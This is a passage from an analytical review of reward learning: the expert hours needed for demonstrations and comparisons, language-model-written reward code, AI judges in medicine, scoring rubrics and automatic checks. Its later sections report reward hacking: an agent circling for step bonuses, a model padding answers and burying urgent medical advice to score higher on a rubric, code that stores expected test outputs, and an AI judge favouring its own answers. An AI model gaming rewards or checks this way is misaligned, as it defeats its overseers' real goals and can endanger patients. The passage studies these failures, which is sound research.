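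In DemPref's simulated arm task, one demonstration saved 10 questions. If each answer takes four seconds, that saves 40 seconds of answering, and a demonstration with awkward controls could easily take longer. But on the real arm, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 10 fewer questions would save more than seven minutes of waiting. Faster computation would remove most of that saving. A participant quoted on the Stanford AI Lab blog found that IRL took less time overall, even with five demonstrations. Participants did not rate DemPref as easier to use.

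Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. They assumed 750 comparisons an hour and added the playing time of the recordings. In Q*bert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations led to a better score than 6,800 without. By their method, that is 2.9 hours of work compared with 9.1. A program made the comparisons, so the comparison time is an estimate of what people would have needed. The totals also leave out the time the tester spent learning the game.

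An hour of demonstrating may also cost more than an hour of judging. The Q*bert recordings took 1.4 hours and saved 7.6 hours of comparisons, so they reduce the total cost only if the demonstrator's hourly pay is less than about 5.4 times the judge's. Comparisons alone would be cheaper if a doctor at $150 an hour gave the demonstrations and people on the minimum wage could judge the results, but adding demonstrations would be cheaper if the same doctor had to do both. This calculation does not apply to games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone made no progress.

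Questions and demonstrations also differ in how much effort they take. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares 12 people who answered a robot's questions with 12 others who gave demonstrations by moving a robot by hand to correct it. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. There was no evidence that questions required more mental effort.

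A designer can build such costs into the choice of questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information each question is expected to provide, and prove that the robot should stop asking when every question's cost exceeds that information. They tested this with simulated users and a cost based on how hard each question was to interpret. To use a specialist's time as the cost, the designer would first have to decide how many bits of information a minute of that time is worth.

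## Replacing expert data with AI-written rewards, AI feedback and automatic checks

When a specialist's time costs too much, a designer can have an AI model write the reward function or judge the agent's behaviour. For some tasks, a program can check the result. These substitutes still depend on knowledge of the task. An AI model gets some of it from its training data, but people often supply the rest when they set up the method.

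### Reward functions written by a language model

In 2023 Xie and colleagues called their method, Text2Reward, "data-free" because nobody has to demonstrate the task or compare attempts. A language model, GPT-4, writes a dense reward function as a short Python program. Its instructions contain:

- the goal in plain words, such as "push the chair to the marked position"
- an outline of the environment as Python classes, which names the robot, the objects and the properties that the program can read
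- useful functions, for example for calculating distances and rotations
- in some runs, working reward code for a similar task

The system runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4, which corrects the program. This step reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. Because it misses code that runs without errors but rewards the wrong thing, a person also watches a video of the trained agent and describes what is wrong. In a cube-stacking test, two rounds of this feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%.

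On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than agents trained on rewards that experts had written and tuned. Xie and colleagues had adjusted the learning algorithm to suit the experts' rewards, so the comparison did not favour GPT-4.

Experts still contributed a good deal. They prepared the outline of the environment, which tells GPT-4 what the robot can measure, and they could supply the first examples of working code. GPT-4 split picking up a cube into approaching, grasping and lifting when it had a suitable example, but with a less suitable one it left the door's movement out of the reward for opening a door. The simulators could also test whether an agent had succeeded, so the researchers knew which rewards had worked.

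### Reward code from eight demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, which they first posted in October 2025, use demonstrations in place of a task description. Their method is inverse reinforcement learning with a program as the reward:

1. A language model reads some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes a set of candidate reward functions.
2. Each candidate gets a score for how well it separates the expert's states from the others, using the classifier that Fu and colleagues designed.
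3. The language model sees a candidate's code and the states it scored badly, and rewrites it. The best candidates survive to the next round.
4. In some tasks, an agent then trains on the best reward, and its attempts become new negative examples.

They tested the method on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with language instructions. The table compares the method with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method and with training on the true reward.

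| Task | True reward | Adversarial method, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

That is a large saving, but the demonstrations came from a bot that solves the tasks optimally. Sapora and colleagues also counted only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, which gives the learner the information that each demonstration ends in success. For three tasks in a phone's clock app, they instead used eight to twelve recordings of people per task. For a simulated humanoid with many joints, the adversarial method with 200 demonstrations did better.

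The rewards separated expert trajectories from random ones perfectly on all 20 BabyAI tasks, including the matching-door task, where the trained agent succeeded only 35% of the time. This is a weak test because random trajectories contain few near misses. In one task, the generated reward often ignored the order in which the agent had to open two doors. In another, it sometimes checked that the agent had picked up and dropped two balls but not where it had dropped them.

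Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant negative example easily fixes such an error. Someone has to notice the error first, which is easier in readable code than in a neural network, where the missing condition would be hard to find among the parameters. Code works less well when the reward depends on raw images, since few people could write a program that recognises a cat from pixels.

### How AI-written rewards fail

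*When LLM Reward Design Fails* had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for 13 tasks and looked for the causes of failure. One recurring fault was reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave a bonus of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. In the other recurring fault, the program used its interface incorrectly, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

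The full method trains an agent briefly on the first program, gives the language model the results with warnings about likely faults, and prompts it for a revision, up to three times.

| Task | No shaping | First program | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
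| Cross a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The agent did best without any help in the last two tasks. These rewards are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

Much of the gain from revision comes from knowledge of how such rewards fail, which people put into the instructions as a list of common mistakes. When the language model received only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% in the first task and 11.5% in the second. Restoring the list, but not the warnings about the particular program, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. When three language models received the list and a complete description of the interface from the start, the interface errors disappeared, and revision brought no statistically significant gain in any of the six combinations of model and task.

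The warnings can also mislead the language model. The program issued a warning whenever reward was high and success was low, but the simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so it issued the warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Potentials from AI models

A faulty score does less harm when it is used as a potential, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. In June 2026, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested this with small vision-language models. Given a short description of the goal, the model picks which of two images of a robot shows more progress. A network learns a score from these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. This score serves as the potential and is capped at 0.9 to keep it below the success reward of 1.

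On seven simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave door, the model chose correctly 48% to 75% of the time. Always picking the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the five tasks where the model beat this baseline, agents learned faster with the potential than with the sparse reward alone. On three of those five, adding the learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning. On the other two tasks, where the model's choices were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly.

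The researchers also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent learned to open the door. The wrong answers slowed it at first, but it later did better than an agent without shaping, perhaps because any consistent incentive makes an agent explore more. The guarantee limited the harm to slower learning because the simulator already supplied a correct reward for success, which a designer would have to build separately for a real kitchen.

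In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026), Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba make a similar proposal using a language model. The model divides a task into subgoals and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to finishing the current one. They offer a proof that errors anywhere in these scores don't change the best policy.

However, their formula breaks the guarantee when the subgoal changes. For a step from s to s′ with subgoal g, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). After the agent finishes a subgoal, the next step subtracts the new subgoal's score, which does not cancel the score the agent just received for the old one. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the model sets a first subgoal 10 steps in the opposite direction. If each subgoal's score rises from 0 to 1 and terminal states have zero potential, going straight to the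 goal earns about 0.91, while visiting the useless subgoal first earns about 1.65. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′), would restore the guarantee.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a task with three states, and the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. They did not test a change of subgoal. They also left a nonzero potential on the final state. This can be seen from the test with a potential of 1 everywhere, which lowered the optimal value from 0.90 to 0.71, whereas setting the final potential to zero would have lowered it to −0.10. By the same calculation, if the final state had a potential of −3 and the others had zero, the agent's best policy would be never to finish the task.

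The researchers trained agents on a larger task with shaping switched off, because querying the language model for scores at every step would have taken weeks on their computers. The agents never got past their first subgoal, because the program that checks whether a subgoal is complete did not recognise the model's wording. So there is no evidence yet on whether these scores speed up learning.

### AI judges and medical experts

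An AI model can also replace the people who judge behaviour. Luu and colleagues use Google's Gemini to rate robots. They ask about one clip at a time because such models tend to report a difference between two clips that are equally good or bad. They also replace the cross-entropy loss with the absolute error to limit the effect of wrong ratings. If the reward model gives a recorded rating a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the absolute error is 1.98. As the probability falls further, the cross-entropy grows without limit, while the absolute error cannot exceed 2. In tasks such as opening a drawer, Gemini mainly saves labour, not expertise, because almost anyone can see whether the drawer is open.

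Medicine is a harder test. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers that four AI systems gave to questions doctors had asked at work. Each physician judged answers to questions in their own specialty, on accuracy and four other qualities. Three of the AI systems then judged the same pairs.

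The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but ranked the others differently. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on every quality. Combining the AI judges did not improve agreement (tau was −0.07).

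With only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and the physicians barely distinguished Claude from Gemini on accuracy. Chance may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but one swap cannot explain values near zero. OpenEvidence, whose specialised tool ranked first, supplied most of the questions and ran the survey. This is a reason for caution about the tool's ranking, but it matters less for the comparison between judges.

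Other studies are more favourable to AI judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that on complex medical judgements, such as diagnosis and safety, AI models agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two AI judges matched the average expert rating more closely than lay raters did. A designer who can't afford experts may therefore do better with an AI judge than with lay raters.

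Physicians and AI models can have similar rates of agreement but make different kinds of error. Collecting more comparisons averages out physicians' independent mistakes, but not a model's leniency or its preference for its own style. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four judges accepted more answers as appropriate than the stricter clinician did. If a judge raises every answer's score by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, but if it overlooks a dangerous omission, its feedback gives the agent no reason to avoid that omission.

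### Scoring rubrics

A rubric divides a judgement into criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to go to hospital. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. Experts can therefore write criteria in advance instead of judging thousands of answers. In HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote criteria for every question.

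Some designers have AI models write the criteria too. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical language model, says that generated rubrics were consistent with experts' rubrics in 92.7% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, counting two criteria as consistent if they had the same general purpose. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics captured the broad intent of human ones but missed fine-grained clinical criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training worked better when the model writing the rubrics could see a reference answer, which supplied some expert knowledge. Evaluating generated rubrics also takes expert work, because most papers compare them with expert-written ones, as *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) points out.

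Even good criteria can make a bad reward when a program adds them up. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, the most important of which is advising that the patient be sent to hospital. An answer that gives this advice and meets four minor criteria earns 0.5, while one that omits it but meets the other nine earns 0.9.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters on such a sum, using medical rubrics, and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set consists of detailed checklists for each case. The second consists of consensus criteria, written by practising clinicians and not used in training, for judging whether the model makes the right decision for the patient.

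| Model | Detailed checklists | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model wrote answers four times as long and often made the urgent advice hard to find. The rubric favoured such answers even before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and found that mentioning one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

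Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. In the example above, suppose the hospital advice and three related points form one group, and the other six points form two groups of three. The answer without the advice now earns 0.6. The answer with the advice earns 0.4 if its four minor points include the three related ones. The gap has halved, but the worse answer still scores higher because the groups' credits are still added together. Similarly, the trained model recovered only part of what it had lost.

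AI judges, not clinicians, applied both sets of criteria. However, two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the sum, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

### Automatic checks

If a program can check the result, the designer doesn't need a learned reward to define the task. Tests can check code, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that reinforcement learning has improved language models most where such checks exist. In the R-AIRL experiments, rewarding correct final answers worked better than the learned reward in every comparison.

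An automatic check usually produces a result only at the end, so the reward is sparse. A learned score for partial proofs could still help as a potential function for reward shaping, while the proof checker supplies the task reward.

People also have to decide what to check. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must make sure the statement expresses the intended theorem. Tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a program that stores the expected outputs would pass them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on imperfect rewards can create new failures, even when the reward depends only on the final outcome. The gains in reward came disproportionately from answers that a more reliable evaluator rejected.

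Programs cannot check most treatment plans this way, because the outcome may take years to appear and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under another plan. Legal drafts and designs for new surgical procedures present similar problems.

### The expert hours that remain

Someone competent has to check whether any substitute for expert data rewards the right thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, concludes that AI judges complement clinical experts and need rigorous validation. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that can identify complete answers may still fail to identify safe ones.

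Validating an AI judge takes much less time than labelling all the training data. If the judge agrees with physicians about 75% of the time, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 290 comparisons. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues typically needed 127 seconds per comparison, so validation would take them about 10 hours, while labelling 5,000 comparisons for training would take 176 hours.

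Such a sample is too small to measure rare errors. If the judge overlooks a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases, 290 comparisons will contain about three examples. The result may also become outdated as training changes the answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the one used for training accepted answers that an independent AI judge rejected. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards. Physicians would have to repeat the validation on new answers as training continues. Five rounds would take about 50 hours, less than a third of the time needed for 5,000 comparisons.
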